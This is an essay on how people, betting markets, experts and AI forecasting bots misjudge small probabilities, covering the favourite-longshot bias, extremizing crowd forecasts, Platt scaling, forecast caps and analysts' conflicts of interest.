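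Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suggest that random errors of memory could produce a similar bias in beliefs. Suppose a person remembers 100 winter days, and it snowed on one of them. To estimate the chance of snow, they go through these memories and count the snowy days, but they misread each memory with a probability of 5%. On average, they will wrongly count about five of the 99 dry days as snowy, and will usually count the one snowy day correctly. Their average estimate will be 5.9% instead of 1%. In general, if the true frequency is p and the chance of misreading a memory is d,

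average estimate = p + d − 2dp

Random errors cancelled out over many judgements in the earlier example of the parole psychiatrist. They don't here, because there are far more dry days to mistake for snowy ones than the other way round. Averaging the forecasts of many people with the same kind of memory would not remove this bias.

The formula also predicts that when people judge each possibility in a long list separately, their probabilities will add up to too much. Suppose six candidates each have a 5% chance of winning an election. With the same 5% error rate, a person would give each of them 9.5% on average, for a total of 57%. If asked for the chance that one of the six will win, the same person would say 32% on average, close to the correct 30%.

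To test their theory, Costello and Watts looked for combinations of judgements in which the errors should cancel. They asked people to estimate four probabilities: that of each of two events, that of both happening, and that of at least one happening. Adding the first two estimates and subtracting the other two should give zero, according to both probability theory and their model. The average was very close to zero, even though the individual estimates were biased. This is hard to explain if people use unrelated rules of thumb for each question.

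People overweight a 1% chance even when it is displayed on a screen in front of them, so errors of memory can't explain this. In 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed that people are often unsure how much a gamble is worth to them, so they move their answer towards a middling default. The researchers called this doubt cognitive uncertainty, and found that people who reported more of it responded less to differences in probability.

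The two explanations can lead to the same numbers. Misreading 5% of memories has the same average effect as giving the true probability a weight of 90% and a default of 50% a weight of 10%. The table compares this with the weighting curve for gains:

| True chance | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting curve | 0% | 5.5% | 19% | 42% | 71% | 91% | 100% |
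| Misreading 5% of memories, or moving 10% of the way to 50% | 5% | 5.9% | 14% | 50% | 86% | 94% | 95% |

The rows are almost the same at 1%, so a single question about a 1% chance could not distinguish the explanations. They differ in where the distortion is largest. A constant rate of error or doubt distorts answers most at 0% and 100%, where the weighting curve has no distortion. Cognitive uncertainty could still fit the weighting curve if people are surer of their answers near 0% and 100%, because they would then move those answers less.

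*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to compare several explanations. In its model, the brain represents a probability as a noisy signal, then estimates the original number using what it has learned about which probabilities are common. Suppose the signal is precise near 0% and 100% but vague in the middle. A signal near 0% could have come from a narrow range of smaller probabilities or a wide range of larger ones, so the estimate tends to be too high. Near 100%, it tends to be too low for the same reason.

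The researchers fitted versions of the model to three sets of data. In the first, 86 people judged what share of the dots on a screen were a particular colour. In the second, 75 people put a cash value on gambles, and in the third, 153 people chose between gambles. The best version estimated the signal's precision at each probability from the data, and in all three tasks the signal was most precise near 0% and 100%. A version with equal precision everywhere predicted too much distortion in the dot judgements near those ends. The best version was also the most flexible, which usually helps a model fit, but it also did better on data that the researchers had kept out of the fitting.

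Tong and colleagues then showed 26 people sets of dots whose proportions clustered around two values. People's estimates moved towards both values, so the distortion depended partly on what they had seen. If forecasting works the same way, a person who mostly answers questions about 10% events might overestimate a 1% chance and underestimate a 30% chance. Their errors would then depend on the mix of questions, so a correction based on one tournament might not suit the next.

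## Does the overweighting show up in real forecasts and betting odds?

The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment could read the probabilities on a screen, but racegoers have to estimate them and lose money when they get them wrong. If people overweight small chances outside the laboratory too, they should pay too much for bets on long shots.

### What longshots pay

Bettors at most racetracks pay too much for bets on unlikely outcomes, relative to bets on likely ones. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) measured it using records of 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001.

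| Bet | Average loss per dollar |
|---|---|
| Horses at odds of 100/1 or longer | 61 cents |
| Horses picked at random | 23 cents |
| The favourite in every race | 5.5 cents |

The track keeps a share of the money, so the average bet loses, but without a bias all three bets would lose about the same percentage. A winning $1 bet at 100/1 returns $101, including the stake, so such a horse must win once in 101 races for its backers to break even. Its backers lose 61% on average, so it wins only about once in 260 races. Snowberg and Wolfers found the same pattern in Australia and Britain, although earlier studies of races in Hong Kong and Japan had not.

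Prediction markets show a similar pattern. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The bias persisted in heavily traded contracts, but may have been weaker in 2025 than in earlier years.

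Kalshi's prices were still fairly good forecasts. If a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average, but the price is only two percentage points too high as a probability. That error adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. People who take the other side pay 95 cents, win 97% of the time and gain about 2% on average.

The evidence from Polymarket, another large prediction market, is less clear. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Their answer depended on how they averaged the returns:

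| What counts equally | Return on contracts under 10 cents | Return on contracts at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each market | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.4% |

An event can contain many markets; the 2024 presidential election had one for each candidate. Cheap contracts did worse in events with many markets, which pulled down the average across markets. This is roughly what would happen if people overrated every name on a long list, as in the earlier example of six election candidates, but the losses didn't grow steadily with the number of markets. The figure for each dollar is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to +8%. Buyers of cheap contracts clearly lost money in politics and cryptocurrency, but not in sports.

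Even where cheap contracts lose money on average, their prices may not overstate the chance of winning. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each market equal weight, contracts under 10 cents paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. This can happen because returns are measured relative to price, so the same error in probability changes the return more when the contract is cheaper. Suppose a 1-cent contract wins 0.5% of the time and an 8-cent contract wins 9% of the time. Their returns are −50% and +12.5%, an average loss of about 19%. But the first price is half a percentage point too high and the second is one point too low, so the prices are too low on average.

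### Why bettors might overpay

Bettors may misjudge the odds, or they may know the odds and enjoy taking risks. Both explanations can fit the returns on simple bets perfectly. To distinguish them, Snowberg and Wolfers looked at more complicated bets, such as the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order.

Simple bets on a horse at 4/1 and on one at 9/1 both lose about 18% on average. If misjudgement causes the bias, bettors misjudge both horses to about the same degree, so an exacta (a bet on the first two horses in order) should have a similar return whichever of the two the bettor puts first. If love of risk causes it, bettors would pay extra for the less likely order, which should therefore have a worse return. The misjudgement model's predictions of exacta prices were wrong by 28% on average, compared with 34% for the risk-love model. For bets on the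 first three horses in order, the errors were 57% and 100%.

The misjudgement model did better, but it relies on bettors judging an exacta in two steps, first who will win and then who will come second. If they judge the combination as a whole, the two models make the same predictions. Snowberg and Wolfers also note that what they call misperception could be a preference, so the test doesn't show that bettors have false beliefs.

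Market fees may also contribute. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees can produce a form of the bias even in a model where prices would otherwise equal the true probabilities. Kalshi's fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent, or 7% of the price, which is far too little to explain a 60% loss. Kalshi charged this fee only to "takers", who accept someone else's offer, but the "makers" who post the offers also lost money on cheap contracts. On Polymarket, the losses also appeared in markets without fees.

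Waiting for a payout can also distort prices. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening within a year, and money in the bank earns 5%. A contract that pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen is worth 0.97 ÷ 1.05, or 92.4 cents today. Betting against the event beats leaving the money in the bank only if a "yes" contract sells for more than 7.6 cents, so the price can stay well above 3 cents. Bürgi and colleagues cite a study of InTrade, an older market, which found the bias only in contracts that were far from closing. But their own prices came from the last ten days of trading, when forgone interest would change the price in this example by only about a tenth of a cent.

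The direction of the error can also change as the outcome gets closer. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that in markets on daily maximum temperatures, longshots cost too much mainly when the outcome was still far off. In the last 1 to 12 hours, favourites cost too much, and this error was nearly ten times as large.

Some bettors may prefer to bet that something will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) examined 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". This habit would raise the prices of unlikely events even if nobody overweighted small probabilities.

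The distortion is much milder at the racetrack than in the laboratory. Snowberg and Wolfers found that Prelec's formula fitted American betting well with its parameter a set to 0.928, where 1 means no distortion. At that value, bettors treat a 1% chance as 1.6%. At 0.65, the value used earlier, they would treat it as 6.7%.

### Experts who say "impossible"

Unlike bettors, experts usually just state how likely an outcome is, without putting money on it. If experts overweighted small chances, the events they called nearly impossible would happen even less often than they said.

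Philip Tetlock's 2005 study found the opposite. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, the study covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" didn't. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that neither years of experience nor access to classified information made a difference.

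These errors substantially worsen the experts' scores. If the experts meant 0% and 100%, their forecasts added 0.0225 to the expected Brier score for the "impossible" events and 0.073 for the "sure things". By comparison, saying 5% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.0016.

Experts have also badly underestimated much smaller risks. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous recalls that before Challenger exploded on the 25th space shuttle launch, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. If NASA had been right, the chance of a disaster in the first 25 launches would have been about one in 4,000. But examples like this are easy to find because people write about the disasters that happened, and rarely about the tiny estimates that turned out to be reasonable.

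### How the same forecasts can look too cautious and too bold

Random error can make people appear to overweight small probabilities in one analysis and underweight them in another. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) pointed out that researchers who reported these opposite errors had grouped their data differently.

Suppose a forecaster judges 300 events. A third have a true chance of 10%, a third 50% and a third 90%. She usually gives the right probability but sometimes slips to the next one on the scale:

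| True chance | Says 10% | Says 50% | Says 90% | Her average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 events | 20 events | 0 | 18% |
| 50% | 20 events | 60 events | 20 events | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 20 events | 80 events | 82% |
| Share that happened | 18% | 50% | 82% | |

In the top row, she looks too cautious because she gives events with a 10% chance an average forecast of 18%. In the "Says 10%" column, she looks overconfident because 18% of the events she puts at 10% happen. Both patterns come from the same 300 forecasts. She has no tendency to exaggerate or play down small chances, but she can only err upwards from the bottom of her scale and downwards from the top.

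Studies of causes of death, like Lichtenstein's, group judgements by the true frequency, as the table's rows do. Tetlock grouped his experts' forecasts by the probabilities they had stated, as the columns do, because nobody knows the true chance of a coup or a recession. His results therefore don't contradict the laboratory results, but they also don't show that experts underweight small chances, since noise alone could have produced some of their errors.

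It is hard to tell how much of the overconfidence came from random error without asking the same experts the same questions twice. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) critiques the work of Erev and colleagues. Anyone using the forecasts can't dismiss the overconfidence, because when this forecaster says 10%, the best estimate is 18%, whatever caused the error. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since averaging forecasts can reduce random error but can't remove a steady tendency to be too sure. Moore and Healy call that tendency overprecision, and they conclude that it is more persistent than overrating one's own performance or thinking oneself better than other people.

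### Why crowds end up too close to 50%

Suppose a thousand people with the same noise as this forecaster all judge one event with a true chance of 10%. Their average will be about 18%, so the best correction to that average is to lower it to 10%. But when one of them says 10%, the best correction is to raise it to 18%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this as one of two explanations for crowds being too cautious. Taking the median avoids this problem. Four fifths of the people in this example say 10%, so the median is exactly right.

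The other explanation is that each person knows only part of what the crowd knows. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that makes the event three times as likely as not. Both forecast 75%, so their average and median are also 75%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, get nine to one, and forecast 90%. If both people had found the same evidence, 75% would be right, so the best correction depends on how much their information overlaps.

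The remedy, called extremizing, is to use a formula to push the combined forecast away from 50%. The Good Judgment Project, a university team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, used it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that the project won by a wide margin every year. They credit new algorithms for combining forecasts, along with finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams and grouping the best together. In a class for Edge (2015), Tetlock named the "extremizing algorithm" as one of four main reasons for the team's performance.

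The tournament victories don't show how much the formula contributed, because the project also had better forecasters. But Satopää and colleagues (2014) list several studies that support extremizing, including one by Mellers's team in which it improved averaged forecasts of international events.

Making the average forecast more extreme can go too far. One objection, raised in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, is that someone has to choose how far to push the average, which gives them another number to adjust until past results look good. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when it would be better to make the average less extreme. This might help when overconfident experts have all read the same reports, because averaging their forecasts would add little information and keep much of their overconfidence.

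### The question changes the answer

The small probabilities people give also depend on how the question is asked. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's answers are biased towards giving each listed possibility the same probability. They suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little.

Suppose an economist believes there is a 2% chance that inflation will exceed 6%, but her answer moves a tenth of the way towards equal shares:

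| Options on the form | Equal share for inflation above 6% | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ranges, one of them above 6% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Above 6% or not | 50% | 6.8% |
| Four ranges, three of them above 6% | 75% | 9.3% |

In five studies, Fox and Clemen found this drift towards equal probabilities for both separate events and numerical quantities. It was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Some apparent overweighting of small probabilities may therefore come from the question format. But the format can't explain why Tetlock's experts were overconfident. His questions in *Expert Political Judgment* might offer three ranges for economic growth, and a drift towards one third each would have made the experts' forecasts less extreme.

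The response scale can affect estimates far more than the list of options does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* reports estimates that superforecasters and experts made in 2022 of the chance of human extinction and other disasters, along with a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample read examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then filled in the blank in "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

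The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. On a percentage scale, 1% can feel like the smallest sensible answer, while a list of rare accidents may encourage people to think of odds of one in millions. Neither answer clearly reflects what the public believes. Many people may have no stable belief about a risk this small, in which case it makes little sense to ask whether they overweight it.

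The institute says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people often ignore a very unlikely event altogether, but give it too much weight when someone asks about it. A survey designed to measure overestimation can therefore cause it.

The superforecasters and experts didn't answer in the "1 in X" format, so there is no similar test of their estimates. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so the tournament's shorter-term questions can't show which group is closer to the truth about extinction.

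Coarse scales cause a simpler problem, because a form that accepts only multiples of 10% forces a forecaster who thinks an event has a 2% chance to enter 0%. Jeffrey Friedman, who studied forecasts of world politics with Mellers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from more precise probabilities were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities.

### What the error costs

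How serious it is to say 5% when the true chance is 1% depends on the penalty. The expected Brier score rises by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016. Another common measure, log loss, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, with the minus sign removed. Its expected value rises by

0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.05) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.025

Forecasting 5% for an event with a 1% chance raises the expected log loss by 44%, from its minimum of 0.056 to 0.081. The expected Brier score rises by only 16%, from 0.0099 to 0.0115. In a market, someone who pays 5 cents for a contract that returns $1 if the event happens loses 80% of the money on average, because the contract is worth 1 cent.

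Log loss also penalizes the opposite error. Saying 0% when the chance is 1% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but the log loss is infinite if the event happens.

Giving decision weights as forecasts would bring a far smaller penalty on the racetrack curve than on the laboratory curve for gains. The penalties in the table use unrounded weights. The racetrack figure for 90% is an extrapolation, since few horses are such strong favourites.

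| True chance | Laboratory weight | Added to Brier score | Racetrack weight | Added to Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 0.002 | 1.6% | 0.00004 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.007 | 11% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.006 | 49% | 0.0001 |
| 90% | 71% | 0.035 | 88% | 0.0003 |

Suppose a machine beats human forecasters by 0.01 on the Brier score. If a fifth of the questions are about events with a true chance of 1%, and people forecast 5% on those questions while the machine forecasts 1%, the human overestimates account for about 0.0003 of the lead, or 3%. Even if every question were like that, they would account for only 16%.

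Forecasters could produce a gap that large, mostly on likely events, if they reported the decision weights measured in laboratories as their probabilities. But there is no good evidence that experienced forecasters do this, and the racetrack curve is far too mild to produce such a gap. The other errors could explain much more of it. A crowd that says 18% when the true chance is 10% scores 0.0064 worse per question, on average, than one that says 10%, and its organisers could correct that with a formula, without replacing any forecasters.

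## Are machine forecasts free of the same distortion?

A formula fitted to recorded outcomes does not tend to exaggerate small chances if it has enough cases to learn from. Language models learned mostly from what people write, so they may have picked up the human habit of exaggerating them.

### Why training pulls forecasts towards the true rate

Developers fit a model by adjusting its parameters until its average penalty on past cases stops falling. Suppose the penalty is the Brier score, and the model gives the same probability q to a group of cases in which the event happened a fraction f of the time. The average penalty grows with (q − f)², so moving q towards f always reduces it. If the event happened in 1% of the cases and the model's forecast is 5%, training lowers the forecast to 1%. Training with log loss or any other strictly proper scoring rule has the same effect. People who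 make the same error don't get this correction unless someone scores their forecasts.

Training a model on the Brier score does little to correct its forecasts of rare events, because the score barely penalises errors in small probabilities. Log loss penalises these errors more, so it is the better training target when small probabilities matter.

Neither rule can make up for missing cases. If an event has a true rate of 1 in 1,000 and the developers have 2,000 past cases, they should expect to find about two events. They may easily find more or fewer:

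| Events in 2,000 cases | Chance of this | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 27% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 18% | 1 in 667 |
| 4 or more | 14% | 1 in 500 or higher |

In the first row, the model assigns the event a probability of zero. A traditional remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary case with the event and one without, so a sample with no events gives an estimate of 1 in 2,002. But the rule also brings back a mild overestimate of small chances. Averaged over all the samples the developers might have drawn, the estimate is now about 1.5 in 1,000, which is about 50% higher than the true chance.

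More data would help, but slowly. The developers need about 100 events to bring the typical error in the estimated rate down to a tenth of the rate. At one event per 1,000 cases, that takes about 100,000 cases. A car insurer has that many, but nobody has that many records of comparable countries for forecasting coups.

### How language models choose between gambles

A language model's first stage of training uses log loss too, but the outcome it predicts is the next word in a text. The model therefore tends to learn how often people write something, which may differ from how often it happens. In a later stage, people compare the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely, but they can't check a probability against an event that hasn't happened yet. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, proposes that models acquire the biases that prospect theory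 describes because human language carries them.

Newer models mostly don't choose like people, at least when they are given the odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices, built from three pairs of gambles. The models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly always took the higher average payoff. Their choices correlated with that policy at 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.14 for the people. However, the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from that policy.

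Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine a weighting curve. Ge and colleagues fitted one version of prospect theory and estimated the weighting parameter at 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 0.79 for people, where 1 means no distortion. A second version fitted about as well, but its estimate for people was 0.13.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used a longer series of lotteries and the weighting formula from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. Putting some of their fitted values of g into that formula shows how much the models differ:

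| Chooser | Fitted g | Weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 0.685 | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.577 | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.814 | 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.888 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.645 | 0.03% |

Two of these models would overweight a 10% chance and two would almost ignore it. But the theory fit the models' choices only loosely, and for two of the seven models tested it fit too badly to be useful. The researchers also forbade GPT-5-Mini and Gemini to calculate average payoffs, which is how a model would normally avoid such errors.

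A curve fitted to a model's bets may show a distortion when the model is simply betting well. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid a coin in one of ten red or blue boxes and asked players to bet on its colour. Fitted curves suggested that five older models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) treated low probabilities as even lower and high ones as even higher, the opposite of what people do. But the models nearly always bet on the more common colour, which is the right policy even when the split is six to four.

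The most recent test, reported in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), covered five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models took a gamble on at least 94% of trials when it had the higher average payoff, and on at most 10% when it had the lower. All the gambles were 50:50, so the test can't show how the models treat small chances.

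A model's beliefs matter more for forecasting than its preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested four families of models on classic psychology questions about both. Larger, newer models had more human-like preferences and more accurate beliefs. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, up from two for its predecessor. The researchers suspect that tuning on human approval explains the human-like preferences, but they didn't test this. These models are also now well out of date.

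### What happens when a model says 5%

Calibration tests compare stated probabilities directly with outcomes, and they show no single bias that all models share. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven model versions' forecasts of football matches with the results. Averaged together, the stated probabilities broadly matched how often the outcomes occurred. Some probability ranges were off, but not consistently in one direction. Calibration also depends on the subject. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 were further off on entertainment and technology.

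Rounding and wording can both distort the small probabilities that models give. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models stated their confidence in their own answers mostly in multiples of 5%. A forecaster who rounds like that has to give a 1% event either 0% or 5%. Models also assign higher probabilities than people do to phrases such as "unlikely", according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), and much of what a forecasting bot reads describes risks in words rather than numbers.

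Models may also hedge. The AIA Forecaster, then running on OpenAI's o3, was asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive the next month. In its notes, the model estimated the chance of the record being broken at about 0.13% in an ordinary week, or roughly 0.6% for the month. Its final answer was 3%, citing unknown risks. That may have been sensible, since the Paris Olympics took place during that month. The record survived, but one outcome can't show whether 3% was too high.

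Separate forecasts from the same model can also contradict each other, as people's decision weights do. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1, with web search, for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, for the chance that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error). For longer lists of outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the totals were off by about 47 points. Averaging ten runs removed 76% of the squared error for the pairs but only 21% for the lists. Most of the error on lists must therefore be systematic, though we can't tell from squared errors whether the totals were too high or too low.

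Extreme probabilities are hard to check, even in live tournaments. Suppose a bot gives a 2% probability on 100 questions, a large share of a contest with about 300, and two of the events happen. That matches the forecast exactly, but if the true rate were 5%, there would still be a 12% chance of two or fewer events. Good average calibration is therefore weak evidence that events a model puts at 2% happen 2% of the time, rather than 1% or 5%.

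Developers can also train a language model directly on outcomes, as Chandak and colleagues did with their version of the Brier score. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes similar training with log loss. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, using a penalty that combined the Brier score, contradictions between related forecasts and distance from the original answers. This lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 on later questions. When they dropped the penalty for contradictions, accuracy improved just as much and contradictions still fell by about half.

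### Correcting the forecasts afterwards

A cheaper remedy leaves the model alone and adjusts its answers. The usual method is Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt proposed in 1999. It converts each probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and then applies

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Developers choose the a and b that give the best score on past questions. A factor a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and one below 1 pulls them toward it. The constant b raises or lowers every forecast, which helps if a bot tends to give "yes" too high a probability.

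Take a = 1.5 and b = 0. A forecast of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.5, which gives 8 to 1, or 89%. The table also shows a larger factor, √3 (about 1.73), which the AIA Forecaster uses:

| Raw forecast | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1.5 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% | 50% | 89% | 98.8% |
| Factor √3 | 0.03% | 0.6% | 8% | 50% | 92% | 99.4% |

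Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, which improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Platt scaling keeps a bot's forecasts in the same order, so the gain came from better calibration. If the adjusted yes-or-no forecasts were well calibrated, the raw ones were off by about 13 percentage points, the square root of 0.016.

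An error that large can't come mainly from overrating unlikely events. Even if every question had a raw forecast of 5% and a true chance of 1.2%, correcting the forecasts would improve the score by only 0.0014, less than a tenth of the improvement Metaculus found. Most of that improvement must have come from correcting larger errors, such as forecasts that were far too close to 50%, or far too close to 0% or 100%.

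Newer models may need less correction, or a different one. When Yuan and colleagues applied the √3 factor to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154. Murphy found no clear overall benefit from Platt scaling for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although early tests showed small gains for Kimi K2.5. A factor that suits one model can make the next one overconfident, so developers have to refit it whenever they change models.

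Prompt instructions can make a similar but rougher adjustment. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That should lower the forecasts for most dramatic events, but nobody fitted the size of the adjustment to outcomes.

### Why winning bots avoid 0% and 100%

Many developers also cap their bots' forecasts. Murphy's system, for example, never submits anything below 2% or above 98%. In Metaculus's survey of its autumn 2025 tournament, 47% of the top 15 winners used a cap, compared with 29% of the lower half of the winners. Among winners, capping correlated with the final score at 0.48. Careful developers may be more likely to add a cap and also to do well for other reasons, so the cap may explain only part of the correlation.

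Capping extreme forecasts can improve a bot's average score if the bot sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the bot forecasts 0.1% and a cap raises this to 2%. Under log loss, which resembles the scoring in Metaculus's tournaments, the cap adds 0.019 to the loss each time the event doesn't happen and subtracts 3.0 each time it does. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about 1 in 157 of the events forecast at 0.1% happen. The rate can easily be higher than that, because bots misread units or mistake open questions for settled ones, and so may give estimates that are right for the question as they understood it but not for the one asked.

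But a 2% minimum makes the bot overstate every smaller chance. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the bot's forecast is 20 times too high, a larger exaggeration than the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment showed for a 1% chance. In a tournament, this barely affects the bot's score. An insurer using the same bot to price rare disasters would have to remove the minimum and find another way to catch the mistakes it guards against.

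### People can use the same formula

Platt scaling works on any probabilities, human or machine, and organisers of human tournaments already push crowd averages away from 50%. Superforecasters might benefit too. In the AIA Forecaster's backtest, a scaling factor of 1.72 improved their scores the most. That is almost the same as the machine's factor, although the researchers chose it with hindsight.

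The machine's remaining advantage is that its errors are easier to measure. If a forecaster always says 20% or 80%, equally often, and needs no correction, the true factor is 1. After 25 questions, the estimate of that factor would have a margin of error of about ±0.7, too wide to rule out 1.5. After 1,000 questions, the margin would be about ±0.1. A bot can answer 1,000 questions in a day, but if the questions are old, leaked answers can make it look better calibrated than it is. Most volunteers never answer that many. Pooling their answers would give a factor for the group, but that factor wouldn't suit every member.

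A bot also stays the same while its developers measure it, provided they keep the same model, prompt and search tools. People learn, tire and drop out, which changes the correction they need. But developers now replace their models every few months, and each time they must start a new record of the bot's forecasts. This makes a bot much harder to correct than a parole table that officials keep for ten years.

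For the rarest events, even this advantage mostly disappears. Most of the questions that determine the factor have forecasts well above 1%, and using the formula for lower forecasts means assuming that the same factor applies there. With a factor of 1.5, the formula turns 1% into 0.1%. Checking that figure would take thousands of forecasts at that level. Even if 0.1% were correct, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no events in 2,000 forecasts.

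## Do forecasters' own interests bias their forecasts?

Correction formulas help forecasters who want to be right, but some forecasters gain more from a particular answer than from an accurate one. The fifth claim for automated prediction is that a machine has no such interest. An employer may reward good news, or officials may approve a plan only if its estimated cost is low. A forecaster's reputation may depend on agreeing with colleagues or on standing out from them. Forecasters may also get more complaints about one kind of mistake than another.

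Wishful thinking differs from deliberately optimistic forecasting because nobody gains from the error. An engineer who believes her bridge will open on time would want to know if she was wrong. Seeing the results of her past forecasts might help her, but it won't help someone who already knows the forecast is too optimistic.

### When good news pays

Stock analysts at banks and brokers forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares to investors. Their employers may also earn fees from the same companies, especially for underwriting, or managing a company's first sale of shares to the public. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that analysts who helped win this business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't.

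They studied 214 "buy" recommendations for companies that first sold shares in 1990 or 1991. Analysts at the bank that led the sale made 112 of the recommendations, and analysts at other firms made 102. These are the average returns, relative to companies of similar size:

| Period | Lead underwriter's picks | Other firms' picks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
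| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| The following 12 months | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' analysts made picks that did 18 percentage points worse over the year than other analysts' picks, even though the underwriters had examined these companies closely before the sale. They also tended to recommend shares that had been falling, as one would expect if they wanted to prop up a client's price. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap, because 12 of the 14 largest underwriters did better when they recommended companies that weren't their clients.

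Sincere optimism is harder to rule out as an explanation for the bias. A company may hire the bank whose analyst already thinks most highly of it, and that analyst may well be the one who overrates it most.

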